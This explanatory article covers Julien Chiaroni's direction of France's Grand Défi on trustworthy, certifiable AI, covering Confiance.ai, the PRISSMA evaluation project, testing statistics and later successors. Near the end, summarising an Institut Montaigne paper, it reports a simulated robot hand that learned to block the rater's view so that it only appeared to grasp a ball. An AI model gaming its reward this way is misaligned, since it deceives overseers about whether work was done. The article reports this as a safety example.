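# Julien Chiaroni and France's Grand Défi programme for trustworthy, certifiable AI

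## Who is Julien Chiaroni, and what was the Grand Défi meant to do?

Julien Chiaroni is a French engineer and research manager who in March 2019 took charge of a state programme on artificial intelligence in products where an error can injure people. The programme was one of France's Grands Défis ("grand challenges"), which invest public money in breakthrough technology with large social and economic effects. Its official title was the question of how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. Chiaroni ran it from the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the office under the French prime minister that manages state investment programmes.

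The programme called its goal *IA de confiance*, or trusted AI. It used the phrase in a fairly narrow engineering sense, to mean AI for which a manufacturer can provide evidence that it works correctly. The goal also covered ethics and fairness, but the programme was aimed mostly at cars, aircraft, medical devices and factory controls.

### From CEA-List to the SGPI

Before the appointment, Chiaroni was director of strategy and programmes at CEA-List, the digital technology institute of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission and a large applied research body. CEA-List has about 1,000 research engineers and technicians at Saclay and Grenoble, who work on AI, digital trust and industrial technology. According to his official biography (Conseil de l'innovation, April 2019), he helped to set the institute's AI strategy and built partnerships between its researchers and companies.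 Many of those partnerships concerned trust in AI and running AI on embedded systems, the small computers inside machines such as cars, so he had already worked with industry on the Grand Défi's subject before he took it over.

His earlier posts were in public administration. From 2008 to 2010 he coordinated the nanoscience and nanotechnology programme of the Agence nationale de la recherche, the French research funding agency, and had roughly €35–40 million a year to allocate. From 2010 to 2012 he was attaché for scientific and university cooperation at the French consulate in Hong Kong and Macau, where he contributed to a joint funding agreement between the agency and its Hong Kong counterpart. He holds an engineering degree and a research master's in materials from Grenoble, and a specialised master's in digital humanities from Sciences Po in Paris. The biography lists no machine-learning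 research. His experience was in building and running programmes, which roughly matched the job description.

In December 2018 the Conseil de l'innovation (2018) announced that it had selected a director for the Grand Défi but would withhold his name until he was free of his employer. It said he had degrees in engineering and political science and was head of strategy at a large research institute. The director was Julien Chiaroni, whose appointment is dated 1 March 2019 by both Inria (2019), the national institute for digital science, and AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence.

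It is less clear when he left the post. The term was three to five years and not renewable, so it should have ended between March 2022 and March 2024. In July 2022 ActuIA, a French news site on AI, still introduced him as director of the AI Grand Défi. The last dated record of him in the post is a Franco-German announcement by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, which ActuIA reported on 7 October 2022. The announcement gives his title as "Directeur des Grands Défis". The plural may mean that he had taken on other challenges by then, or it may be a loose use of the title. ActuIA's *Julien Chiaroni* page, which lists seven articles starting in May 2021, has nothing after that report.

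Little of the public record from those years is Chiaroni's work alone. The main text he signed alone is a five-page article published in the journal *Enjeux numériques* in March 2021. Two months later, he and Sonja Zillner edited the *Franco-German position paper on "Speeding up Industrial AI and Trustworthiness"* (2021), a twelve-page consultation document that summarises workshops and feedback from many participants. He gave the July 2022 interview jointly with Arno Pons of the think tank Digital New Deal, and the answers do not distinguish his views from Pons's.

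### How the state chose the subject

The Grand Défi grew out of the national AI strategy that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2018. MESRI, the ministry for higher education and research, put the strategy's budget at €1.5 billion over the five-year presidential term, including nearly €400 million for calls for projects and breakthrough challenges. AI was also to be the first field of a new Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie (innovation and industry fund).

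That fund worked like an endowment. The state put in €10 billion, made up of about €1.6 billion from selling shares in Engie and Renault and the rest in EDF and Thales shares. It planned to spend only the return, about €250 million a year. The Grands Défis were to receive about €150 million of this annually, but by April 2019 the government had reduced that to €120 million to make room for a plan on batteries.

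The Conseil de l'innovation, a body of six ministers and six outside figures from business and research, chose the subjects. At its first meeting, on 18 July 2018, it required each challenge to address a little-explored technical obstacle, meet a social need, lead to a marketable product or service, and draw on strong French laboratories and companies (Conseil de l'innovation, 2018). For the first round, the government relied on consultations already held for the AI report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The Conseil picked two subjects: using AI to improve medical diagnosis, and securing and certifying AI systems. It added energy storage in December 2018, then cybersecurity and the biological production of medicines in April 2019.

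Each challenge had a single director with broad powers. The director was to define the lines of research and the form of funding, lead the selected teams, question and evaluate their projects, and work with the administration to remove regulatory obstacles. Work on regulation was important for certifiable AI because certification depends on regulators as much as on engineers.

The Conseil's 2018 text on the challenge had little to do with certification, despite the title. The stated aim was transparency and auditability, so that people could observe, understand and check how an autonomous system works. The Conseil suggested methods for finding bias in an algorithm and its training data, models that are easier to explain, clearer user interfaces, and research on what people accept as an explanation. It cited the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, as an example.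 It also mentioned formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program has a given property, as a possibility. The work was to concentrate on proofs of concept, and the plan did not include technical standards.

Three years later, according to the press release *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), the Grand Défi was meant to build tools that guarantee the trust people place in products containing AI, and so provide a technical framework for the European regulation then being prepared. Explanation was still included, but as one property among several. This change in emphasis happened under Chiaroni, whose job was to define the lines of research, so he was probably responsible for some of it. But the industrial partners spent nine months drawing up the engineering roadmap together, and no document distinguishes his contribution from theirs.

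In July 2019, four months after Chiaroni's appointment as director, eight French industrial companies signed a *Manifeste pour l'intelligence artificielle au service de l'industrie*, pledging to make AI a source of growth and jobs in their sectors. Six of them (Airbus, Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo) later joined Confiance.ai, the engineering part of the Grand Défi. The Conseil had chosen the programme's subject a year before the manifesto, and had already listed Renault, Thales, Airbus and Safran among possible partners. The manifesto gave Chiaroni a group of large companies publicly committed to the same goal.

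The funding appears under several names. The 2018 plans assigned the Grands Défis to the innovation and industry fund. At the launch of Confiance.ai in July 2021, the transport minister, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, attributed €30 million to the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, the state's older "investments for the future" programme. In its 2022 announcement, VDE attributed the same €30 million to the France 2030 investment plan. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) set out the second phase of the AI strategy under that plan. This looks like one grant, so adding the figures would count it twice. The Grand Défi also spans both phases of the strategy. France's national AI coordinator, writing in ActuIA (2024), dates the first phase to 2018–2022 and the launch of the second to mid-2022.

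### Why learned software is hard to guarantee

The programme calls a system critical if its accidents, breakdowns or errors could have serious consequences for people or property. In *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, Chiaroni (2021) illustrated the distinction with a remark from a speech by the armed forces minister: a machine that errs at Go or recommends the wrong film spoils an evening at worst. But a driverless car that misjudges a situation can kill. He added that people have sometimes fooled automated guidance by altering what the car perceives, even sending it into oncoming traffic. Search engines and voice assistants are mostly not critical, and he did not propose to certify them.

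France had long experience with conventional critical software, such as that in aircraft and trains. Programmers write the rules for this software, so engineers can start from a specification of what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and for some properties prove that the code can never violate them. With machine learning, engineers can't trace requirements to code in this way. In Chiaroni's account, developers use data to estimate a model from observations, where earlier they would have programmed the function. Nobody writes down the rule by which a network distinguishes a pedestrian from a signpost, so an inspector has no rule to read. Chiaroni compared this to a black box, where one can judge what goes in and what comes out without knowing what happens in between. The user generally does not know how the system works, and the designer does not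 know how to guarantee that it works properly.

At a January 2022 webinar of the Académie des technologies, where Chiaroni presented validation methods, Claude Le Pape of Schneider Electric argued that learned models reduce some risks of error and create others. A camera system may well recognise obstacles that no hand-written rule would have caught, but it is difficult to know where it will fail.

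This is why the programme relied so heavily on the operational domain (*domaine d'emploi*), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and its behaviour must be guaranteed. For a shuttle bus, that might be a fixed route in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. Training data should represent the domain, tests should cover it, and the system should stay inside it when in use. Chiaroni counted staying inside the domain as part of controllability, the assurance that a system does what people expect of it and nothing else. He treated robustness, the ability to keep giving correct answers in unfamiliar situations or under attack, as a separate property, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

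He also insisted on assessing the whole system. An AI-based system combines data, one or more algorithms and the hardware they run on, and the same algorithm can behave acceptably in one product and badly in another. Certifying an algorithm alone would therefore provide little evidence about the car that contains it. The argument seems sound, but it makes assessment more demanding, because a favourable result for one product does not carry over to the next, and an assessor has to consider the context of use and changes over the product's life.

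People often confuse testing, conformity assessment and certification. Testing means running the system and recording what it does. Conformity assessment compares those results, along with other evidence, against stated requirements. Certification is a formal attestation, usually from an independent body, that the product, service or system meets those requirements. If no one has settled what counts as good enough, a company can test its system but cannot assess its conformity.

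Showing that a system is reliable by testing alone also requires many runs. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million independent runs takes about three million runs without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the runs resemble real use. Chiaroni raised both problems, asking how to run enough tests and whether the data represent the operational domain.

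At the same webinar, Guillaume Avrin spoke for the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national measurement and testing laboratory. The LNE was already evaluating AI applications, but it certified its clients' processes for design, development, testing and maintenance rather than the applications themselves. Such a certificate shows that a company works in an orderly way, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular vehicle will brake in time.

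### The three pillars

In his 2021 article, Chiaroni divided the task into three problems: designing the systems safely, knowing how to evaluate them, and creating the standards that would eventually allow certification. PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* page describes the Grand Défi as having the same three parts.

Confiance.ai was the engineering pillar. It aimed to establish how a company can design an AI-based system so that evidence of its reliability accumulates from data preparation through to maintenance. Chiaroni hoped this evidence would reduce the number of tests needed at the end. IRT SystemX, a technological research institute at Saclay, set up and ran the programme, which began work in January 2021 with thirteen industrial and academic partners and a budget of €45 million. Emmanuelle Escorihuela chaired its steering committee. The partners were the six signatories of the manifesto,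 Atos, Naval Group, Sopra Steria, the CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and SystemX itself. The CEA, Chiaroni's former employer, was therefore a member of the largest project under his direction, which is unsurprising because few French laboratories are qualified in the field.

The second pillar dealt with conformity assessment, or how an outside party can establish that an existing system works as it should. The project for this pillar was PRISSMA, which focused on automated transport. Its scope was narrower than that of Confiance.ai, whose first sectors also included energy, defence and shipping.

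The third pillar was standards, led by AFNOR, the French national standards body. This work was meant to define the requirements an assessor should apply and a common vocabulary for them. Chiaroni thought laws and broad principles such as robustness or the absence of bias were essential, but that someone had to demonstrate that a given system respected them, as other industries already did. At the launch of Confiance.ai, he described the programme as giving a technical "framework" to the European Commission's proposed regulation on AI, which later became the AI Act.

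The pillars depended on one another. Engineers needed to know which evidence an assessor would accept, and assessors needed industry-wide requirements, which only the standards could provide. But the three ran on different timetables. The SGPI could fund French engineers and laboratories directly, while international and European standards committees, where France is one of many participants, would decide much of what those engineers had to prove.

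## How did he propose to certify a system that contains machine learning?

In *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, Chiaroni proposed to seek guarantees from the whole product and the way engineers build it, because the algorithm alone could not provide them. He started from the opacity of deep learning, which is tolerable in a film recommender but not in a critical system. The manufacturer of a critical system must therefore guarantee its reliability, safety and availability, and sometimes obtain a certificate.

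### From the algorithm to the whole system

Chiaroni counted the data as a component of the product because the learned function depends so heavily on them that an assessor can't leave them out. A product may also combine several kinds of algorithm. He gave the example of a decision aid in which machine learning derives rules from a large database and a rules engine applies them. An assessor who examined only the engine wouldn't notice if the rules were bad. The electronics also matter, because a network compressed to fit a car's processor may behave differently from the version tested on a server. Someone also has to establish the conditions in which the product will work, and those conditions can change during its life.

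He then sorted the requirements for such a system into three groups, and acknowledged that they overlap:

- **Responsible.** The system respects ethical values and fundamental rights. His example of a failure was an algorithm whose biases discriminate against a group of people.
- **Reliable and explainable, or auditable.** The system can inform users or designers about its limits and the reasons for its decisions. For autonomous systems he stressed auditability, which lets people understand a wrong decision afterwards and correct it.
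- **Certification.** The product conforms to specific requirements, at a level that depends on how critical it is, and standards exist to define them. This group applies only to some sectors and uses.

The reliability group includes robustness, which means giving correct answers even in unfamiliar situations or under attack, and controllability, which means doing only what people expect, within the operational domain. A shuttle whose domain excludes snow shows controllability by stopping safely when snow begins, and robustness by recognising a pedestrian through the first flakes.

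Certification is a judgement an outside body makes from evidence, so it is an odd item in a list of system properties. It fits his argument because he wanted certification to depend on reliability, robustness, reproducibility and security, and he noted that evidence about these properties also partly explains the system. This seems to allow certification of a network that nobody can fully interpret, provided the evidence about its behaviour is strong enough.

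### Evidence from design and evidence from tests

Some of that evidence would come from the design process. Chiaroni wanted tools for each stage, from assembling a database that represents the operational domain to verifying the algorithms and integrating them with the hardware and the human operator. Engineers would record at every stage how they had met the specification. He expected these records to reduce the final testing, but he gave no rule for how much testing they could replace.

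The rest would come from evaluating the finished system. He relied mainly on simulation for this, with scenarios that represent the operational domain and even possible changes to it. He suggested feeding real data into the simulator and comparing its results with real trials.

He named several difficulties with testing a learned function. Such testing measures the quality of a statistical estimate, so the result means little if the data don't cover the operational domain, and over-represented cases can bias the system. He also asked which metrics to use. A pedestrian detector can have an excellent average score and still miss the few people who step out from behind a van. Another difficulty was how to run enough tests. The question "What is 'enough'?" appears in the journal's English translation, *Building trust*, but not in the French.

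His last difficulty was that certifying a network through simulation depends partly on trusting the simulator. A regulator can accept simulated results as proof only if someone has qualified the simulation tools and models and can reproduce the tests.

### How many hours would be enough?

The following calculation, which is not Chiaroni's, illustrates the scale of the testing problem. In its 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, the European Commission suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show through test driving alone that its vehicles do better than this.

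If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 0.05, so T must be at least ln(20)/λ, or roughly 3/λ. With λ at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the manufacturer needs about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night some 34 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 54 years.

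Even these figures hold only if the software and the traffic stay the same throughout. A manufacturer that retrains its network in the third year can't simply count the hours driven before the change.

Driving before launch therefore can't supply the proof by itself. Simulation can add hours cheaply and concentrate on dangerous situations that real vehicles seldom meet. But if the simulator never reproduces the reflection that confuses a camera, no amount of simulation will reveal the fault. Design evidence can rule out some causes of failure, such as a training set without night-time images, before any test. An assessor then has to judge a mixture of evidence, to which no simple 95% figure applies.

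The Commission's regulation takes this mixed approach. It combines traffic scenarios, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, a check on the credibility of simulation tools, and reporting once vehicles are in service. Manufacturers may use metrics other than the fatality rate if they can justify them. Chiaroni's article came out more than a year before the regulation, but nothing suggests that one led to the other.

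### PRISSMA: from specification to road test

PRISSMA, the Grand Défi's evaluation project, tried to turn this kind of mixture into a procedure for automated road transport. It ran from April 2021 to April 2024 and focused on shuttles and small automated robots, which PRISSMA's *The project* calls droids. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2021* lists partners including Université Gustave Eiffel, the test company UTAC, Valeo, the CEA, Inria, the public research centre Cerema, the Paris transport operator RATP and IRT SystemX. STRMTG, the state body that accredits organisations to assess the safety of such transport systems, took part in all eight work packages.

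The LNE's main contribution to PRISSMA was to help define what an assessor should demand, though its staff also worked on the project's simulation trials. In *Tests and audit requirements*, Rémi Régnier of the LNE, Girard-Satabin and colleagues went through the performance requirements in the Commission's regulation and found that none refers to an AI component. PRISSMA therefore wrote its own requirements. For example, designers should keep records that help explain automatic decisions, so that investigators can use them after an accident. How long they should keep them depends on how critical the function is.

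*Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting method. Assessors first map the route using a common vocabulary for the road, weather, traffic, digital infrastructure and operating limits. They then divide it into uniform sections and derive scenarios for each. In one scenario, the automated vehicle has a green light at a junction while a lorry hides a cyclist who is about to cross without giving way. Assessors express each scenario as ranges of parameters, such as speeds and distances, and each combination of exact values is a separate test. The number of combinations grows very quickly, and proving that the tests cover the domain remained one of the project's main difficulties.

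The project ran five simulation experiments using digital versions of five test sites. Arbaretier and colleagues report that some systems performed exceptionally well in simulation and then failed in the real world, which is the most important result for Chiaroni's argument. They don't say how many systems failed or by what margin, so it is hard to tell how serious the gap was. Still, the failures confirm that an assessor can't trust a simulator's results without checking them.

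The partners worried that a manufacturer might tune its vehicle to the official approval tests on the track, much as a network can memorise its training data, so they proposed making pedestrian crossings partly random. Other tests repeated the same crossing to see whether the vehicle reacted consistently, or checked its response when dirt covered the camera. The partners also used augmented reality to put virtual obstacles in front of a real vehicle, which tests the hardware in a dangerous scene without endangering anyone.

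The road test took place in Paris in autumn 2023, on a route of about two kilometres linking the Austerlitz, Lyon and Bercy stations. Valeo supplied a prototype that could drive itself under defined conditions, with a safety driver on board. According to Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues, in *POC implementation in real conditions*, it drove for 8 hours and 48 minutes, 79% of that in automated mode. The team compared events on video with 15 planned scenarios and selected 35 events for detailed analysis. The time an operator needed to go through the video by hand limited the number of events.

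The team wanted to try out the method rather than rate Valeo's vehicle, and the test showed that people could apply the method in dense traffic. But seven hours of automated driving, compared with the 30 million in the calculation above, provided almost no evidence about rare accidents. The team took its metrics from the Commission's regulation. Jonville and colleagues suggested adding AI-specific measures later, perhaps from Confiance.ai, so the engineering and evaluation pillars were not yet fully connected.

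RATP separately tested software that watches roadside cameras and alerts a control centre. Over three weeks, staff confirmed 148 of 151 traffic-jam alarms, 28 of 29 crowd alarms and 24 of 25 alarms for special vehicles, but only 19 of 29 obstacle alarms. At one corner, the software repeatedly reported an obstacle on rainy days, when the wet ground reflected a street lamp. This is the kind of gap in an operational domain that Chiaroni had in mind. These figures measure how many alarms were correct, not how many real obstacles the software missed, which matters more for safety. The partners had also hoped to send the alerts to the vehicle but did not manage to.

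### Security and the approval file

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recognises two certification methods, but Arbaretier and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet applied either to an AI-based system. Both methods also require a lot of work for a result that covers a limited target at one point in time. For cybersecurity, PRISSMA instead proposed to start with a risk analysis of the whole transport system and then examine the most sensitive parts more closely. Less sensitive parts might need only a declaration from the supplier.

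The test results, security analysis and audit evidence would go into an approval file. Under French rules, the vehicles need their own approval first. The operator then has to show that the entire service is safe, including the control centre and any roadside equipment, and accredited assessors give an opinion on the file.

PRISSMA did not expect this file to contain an exact proof of safety. Arbaretier and colleagues call such a proof illusory, because road situations are endlessly varied and the mathematical methods that can handle this variety need very restrictive assumptions. They recommend also auditing how the manufacturer works, including how it manages AI within its engineering process and tracks software versions. In *Evidence to be provided on the development process*, Marliere, Habib and colleagues examined which approval requirements evidence from development could cover. Chiaroni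 had proposed using design evidence in this way, in place of some testing. But when the project ended, the partners were still asking how much evidence is sufficient and when an assessor may stop testing.

Updates were another unsolved problem. When engineers correct a learned model after an accident, they have to show that the correction hasn't made it worse in situations it used to handle well. Arbaretier and colleagues found only partial solutions, and estimated that testing and approving an update could take six months to a year. They also described automatic detection of leaving the operational domain as a prototype, but the Commission's regulation already requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the limits of its domain, anticipate leaving it and bring itself to a safe stop.

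The PRISSMA project ended with a white paper, 43 published reports listed in its *Livrables et publications*, and a method that its partners had tried out only in parts. They left applying it to a complete system for future work. PRISSMA did not measure whether design evidence would substantially reduce testing, as Chiaroni hoped, so it supports his account of the problem better than it supports that hope.

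### How does this compare with aviation?

Aviation is a good comparison because its regulators have long experience certifying critical software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI roadmap in 2020. Chiaroni cited the roadmap in his article, so any later agreement between him and the agency is not fully independent confirmation.

EASA's position is still fairly close to Chiaroni's. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence that a system containing AI works safely and dependably throughout its declared operational domain. This evidence includes robustness tests, checks that the data are representative, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft safety assessment. EASA also advises authorities to consider these themes together rather than as separate checklists, which is roughly Chiaroni's argument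 for assessing the whole system.

EASA went further in turning the idea into rules in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 means AI that assists people, and Level 2 means AI that collaborates with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

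Chiaroni's leading example was a driverless car, and PRISSMA worked on vehicles that can drive without a human ready to take over. EASA began with less ambitious systems, which work alongside a person. Its approach supports the use of operational domains, data controls and whole-system assessment, but it doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough with no human there to catch an error.

### Does the method work for general-purpose models?

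Chiaroni's article does not discuss general-purpose models, which accept almost any request in ordinary language. His method would be difficult to apply to them directly because so much of it depends on the operational domain. An assessor can ask whether a set of street images represents a shuttle route, but it is much less clear what a model's data should represent when users want contracts, computer programs and medical advice. Controllability has the same problem because it requires someone to say in advance what the system should and shouldn't do.

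PRISSMA's method makes even narrower assumptions. Arbaretier and colleagues assume that training has finished and that the same input always produces the same output. Many general-purpose models can give different answers to the same input, and suppliers often replace them with new versions. The white paper mentions generative AI mainly as a field where evaluators often test performance under ideal conditions, with carefully worded prompts. It says such tests can't secure a critical system.

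The case for assessing the whole system still applies when a company puts a general-purpose model into a product with a narrow task. Suppose a maintenance aid reads fault reports for one type of engine and can only choose from a fixed list of inspections. The product has an operational domain even though the model inside it does not, so an assessor can test the product against that domain. The design evidence would be weaker than Chiaroni wanted, because a manufacturer that buys a model usually can't document its training data. The manufacturer would have to rely more on testing and on limits built around the model.

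An assistant that takes on open-ended tasks has no comparable boundary. Assessors can still keep audit records and search for harmful failures, as in the worst-case evaluations that Arbaretier and colleagues describe. Such a search needs no complete list of intended uses, but it can only show that failures exist. If it finds none, the assessor still has no defined conditions under which to guarantee the system's behaviour.

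## What did Confiance.ai deliver, and what followed it?

Confiance.ai delivered an engineering method, a catalogue of software to support it and a few industrial trials. Its partners have not named any product that was certified with the help of this work. At the launch, Chiaroni presented the programme as a technical framework for the future AI Act, but he has made no known statement about its results. He last appears as director in October 2022, two years before the work ended, so the evidence on results comes from the partners and, more briefly, from the state's auditors.

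### Seven projects at two sites

The thirteen founding partners, led by IRT SystemX, put teams at Saclay and Toulouse. *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*, a call that SystemX sent to university laboratories in December 2020, lists seven projects. Five were to develop tools and methods for characterising trusted AI, designing it, managing its data, verifying it and running it on embedded hardware. Of the other two, one was to collect industrial use cases and integrate the results, and the other was to revise the partners' existing engineering processes. The launch press release groups the work under five similar lines.

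The budget for 2021 to 2024 was €45 million. According to the transport minister, the state provided €30 million of this, which leaves €15 million for the partners to provide. But the 2020 call seems to assign the €30 million to the Grand Défi as a whole, so Confiance.ai may not have received all of it.

*Programme « Confiance.ai »* also reports more than 300 full-time equivalents. If €45 million had funded 300 people for four years, each would have cost about €37,500 a year, which is too little for an engineer in France. The figure probably means person-years over the whole programme, or includes staff whom the partners paid separately.

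The consortium grew through open calls. By autumn 2022, twelve start-ups and small companies had joined, and the programme had set up eight doctoral theses and four postdoctoral posts, ActuIA reported. By March 2024, the consortium had 25 industrial and 17 academic partners.

### What does an engineer do with the method?

The programme began by interviewing its industrial partners. They were interested in AI but slow to adopt it, mainly because they had no reliable design framework. The end-to-end method was meant to supply one. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), a paper from the programme's first year, divides the work into specifying the domain, engineering the data, and designing, implementing, evaluating and deploying the algorithm.

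Suppose an engineer is building a camera system to count gas bottles in a storage yard. The first step is to specify the operational domain, which includes the types of bottle, the camera positions, the light and the weather. The engineer also decides which properties the system needs, such as robustness to rain, and how to measure each one. Without this step, nobody can tell later whether the test images were suitable.

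The engineer next collects and labels images, then checks whether they cover the domain. DQM, a software library that SystemX developed with Atos and the CEA, can help with this check. Some of its metrics describe the data before any model exists, such as how diverse and representative the images are. Others measure how the data affect the trained system's performance. If nearly all the images show sunny afternoons, the engineer can collect others or generate synthetic ones. A second tool, DebiAI, lets the engineer explore a dataset and compare a model's results in different contexts, so that a good average doesn't hide poor counts at night.

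At the design stage, the engineer looks for learning methods that provide some guarantee by construction. Examples in the 2020 call include models that incorporate known physics and components that detect when they have left their normal operating zone. The call lists these as scientific obstacles, so in 2020 they were still research topics rather than techniques ready for engineers to use.

The model then has to run on the camera's processor. The engineer checks that the embedded version still matches the one developed on a server, estimates its speed and energy use, and works out how a hardware fault would affect its output. The next step is evaluation, with tools for testing robustness, explaining results and quantifying uncertainty. The evaluation should be more demanding for more critical systems.

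After deployment, monitoring software checks that the system stays within the conditions its designers specified. The programme produced TADkit, which combines more than ten methods of detecting anomalies in series of measurements, such as readings from factory sensors. Martin Royer, an architect in the data science and AI team at IRT SystemX, puts it at level 3 of technological maturity. On the usual nine-level scale, that is an experimental proof of concept, far from ready for a manufacturer to rely on in an aircraft.

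### Counting bottles at night

Air Liquide, which supplies industrial gases, used cameras and a learned model to count the gas bottles it stored outdoors. Most of the training images were taken during the day in sunny weather, and the counts became noticeably worse at night or in the rain.

The Confiance.ai team changed the model's input rather than gather and label many more images of bad conditions and retrain it. A library called NeuralDE first removes raindrops and snowflakes from each picture and turns night scenes into daytime ones, so the counting model receives images like those it was trained on. According to SystemX, this halved the counting error at night and brought precision above 98%. If precision here means the share of bottles counted correctly, the error fell from under 4% to under 2%.

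That is a useful gain, but the published accounts do not give the number of test images or separate figures for rain and snow. The technique also moves part of the risk to the software that redraws a night scene as day. That software could erase a bottle or add one that isn't there, and the count would then be wrong even if the counting model worked perfectly. An assessor would have to test the two together, as Chiaroni's argument for assessing whole systems implies.

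Martin Gonzalez, who led the robustness project, says Air Liquide has deployed NeuralDE in its production chain. This is the clearest example of a Confiance.ai tool in regular industrial use. But a miscounted bottle costs money and is unlikely to hurt anyone, so this deployment provides little evidence about the braking or flight-control systems that the Grand Défi targeted.

Renault's case was more closely related to safety. The company had a system that inspected the welds on vehicle frames and had already shown that it was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where a person checked the welds, especially critical ones. The partners evaluated the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring, the first time anyone had applied the whole method to one case. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day*, an account of the results presented in March 2024, includes no error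 rate for the welds and leaves it unclear whether the managers changed their minds. Their decision would have been a good test of the programme, which was supposed to solve problems like their reluctance.

Thales tried the method on software that finds objects of interest in aerial images. Its engineers verified the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data and scored the system on several trust properties. CEA-List describes these as initial steps needed before industrial rollout.

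### How much did the partners use?

Counts of the software vary with what people included. In autumn 2022, ActuIA reported that more than 100 components were under design, at different levels of maturity. In March 2024, CEA-List counted more than 60 that the programme had evaluated and made accessible, including 30 it had developed itself. Selecting and testing existing software was part of the plan from the start, and may be as valuable as a new tool to a company that doesn't know which robustness library to trust. The programme also published 120 documents.

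There is some evidence of use, nearly all of it from the companies and institutes that took part:

- Safran installed the first version of the software environment on its own server in 2022, because its work was too sensitive for a public cloud. It was still planning to test the explanation and robustness tools on its own cases.
- Sopra Steria used the tools to evaluate explainability and robustness in several business applications.
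- Naval Group and Valeo have built DQM into their own engineering methods.
- Thales and Safran contributed cases on which the partners tested DebiAI.

These companies helped pay for and design the tools, so their interest is weak evidence that outsiders would adopt them. It is better evidence that the tools fit real engineering departments, which was one of the programme's aims. None of these examples involves a certificate. As well as the tools, certification would have needed agreed requirements and an assessor prepared to accept the evidence, and Confiance.ai controlled neither. So the lack of a certified product doesn't show that the tools failed, but it leaves the last step of Chiaroni's plan untested.

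### What did the auditors find?

The main independent assessment of the Grand Défi is a few lines in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. The report credits Confiance.ai with putting more than a hundred software components online and publishing a white paper in October 2022. It does not examine whether the tools work or whether companies save money by using them.

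The court criticised the management of the two AI Grands Défis, this one and the one on medical diagnosis. It found that both lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the departures also led to patchy tracking of money and results. The court does not name Chiaroni or anyone else. Relying on a single director with a non-renewable term seems, predictably, to have left the work vulnerable to that director's departure. Confiance.ai still continued to its planned end, probably because SystemX and the industrial partners ran it from day to day.

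The court also mentions a different scheme, Challenges IA, whose results indirectly support the case for the programme. An evaluation by the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, found that the organisations sponsoring these challenges adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. Nobody had rigorously evaluated how robust the systems were for their intended use. Confiance.ai's tools address that gap, although nobody has measured whether they raise the adoption rate.

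### The European association and other successors

The programme ended in September 2024. Its partners had already announced plans for a foundation to maintain the method and the open-source tools, which they hoped to make a worldwide de facto standard. This became the European Trustworthy AI Association, also known as the European Trustworthy AI Foundation. According to ActuIA, it is meant to distribute the tools, bring together a European community and align technical solutions with regulation. It also belongs to a wider group, the AI Trust Alliance, which connects it to work on labels for AI systems.

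Other parts of the programme led to services and teaching. Airbus Protect offers tools for regulatory compliance, and Sopra Steria helps companies put AI into production. The partners also planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. SystemX and the engineering school CentraleSupélec created a specialised master's in trusted AI, whose first class of 12 began in September 2024. In Quebec, the Confiance IA programme signed a cooperation agreement with its French counterpart.

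These successors have kept the programme's results available, but it is harder to judge whether they can keep them up to date. Open-source safety tools need continuous maintenance as models and programming libraries change, and a voluntary association has to find the money and engineers that a four-year state grant used to supply. The partners also wanted new research on generative AI, cybersecurity, and hybrid systems that combine physical models with machine learning.

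### The French case for general-purpose models

Confiance.ai took up generative AI late. In April 2023, while the programme was still running, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne published Milo Rignell's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*, which argued that France should specialise in the safety of general-purpose models. The paper argued that Europe was too far behind the United States and China to catch up on raw performance, but could still lead on safety because the companies with the most computing power had not solved that problem.

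Rignell argues on technical grounds that larger models do not automatically become more reliable. He cites a 2021 test in which bigger language models were no more truthful than smaller ones. He also describes a simulated robot hand that people trained by rating its behaviour. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the person watching so that it appeared to succeed. More data or chips would not fix this, because the fault was in the objective. The 2021 test covers models far weaker than today's, but the robot example does not depend on model size.

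The note proposes a new Grand Défi with an initial €100 million, more than twice the budget of Confiance.ai. It would have its own legal structure and independent management, and would aim to create one or two companies able to compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Rignell counts Confiance.ai and the CEA among the French strengths the new programme could build on, citing their systems engineering and experience with formal proof.

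The argument is weakest here because a formal proof needs a precise specification, and Rignell himself says that specifying what people want is a central problem with general-purpose models. He recommends a separate research centre on human preferences to work on it, so he does not assume that French expertise in critical systems would be enough. The experience with testing, documentation and monitoring probably transfers better than the proofs.

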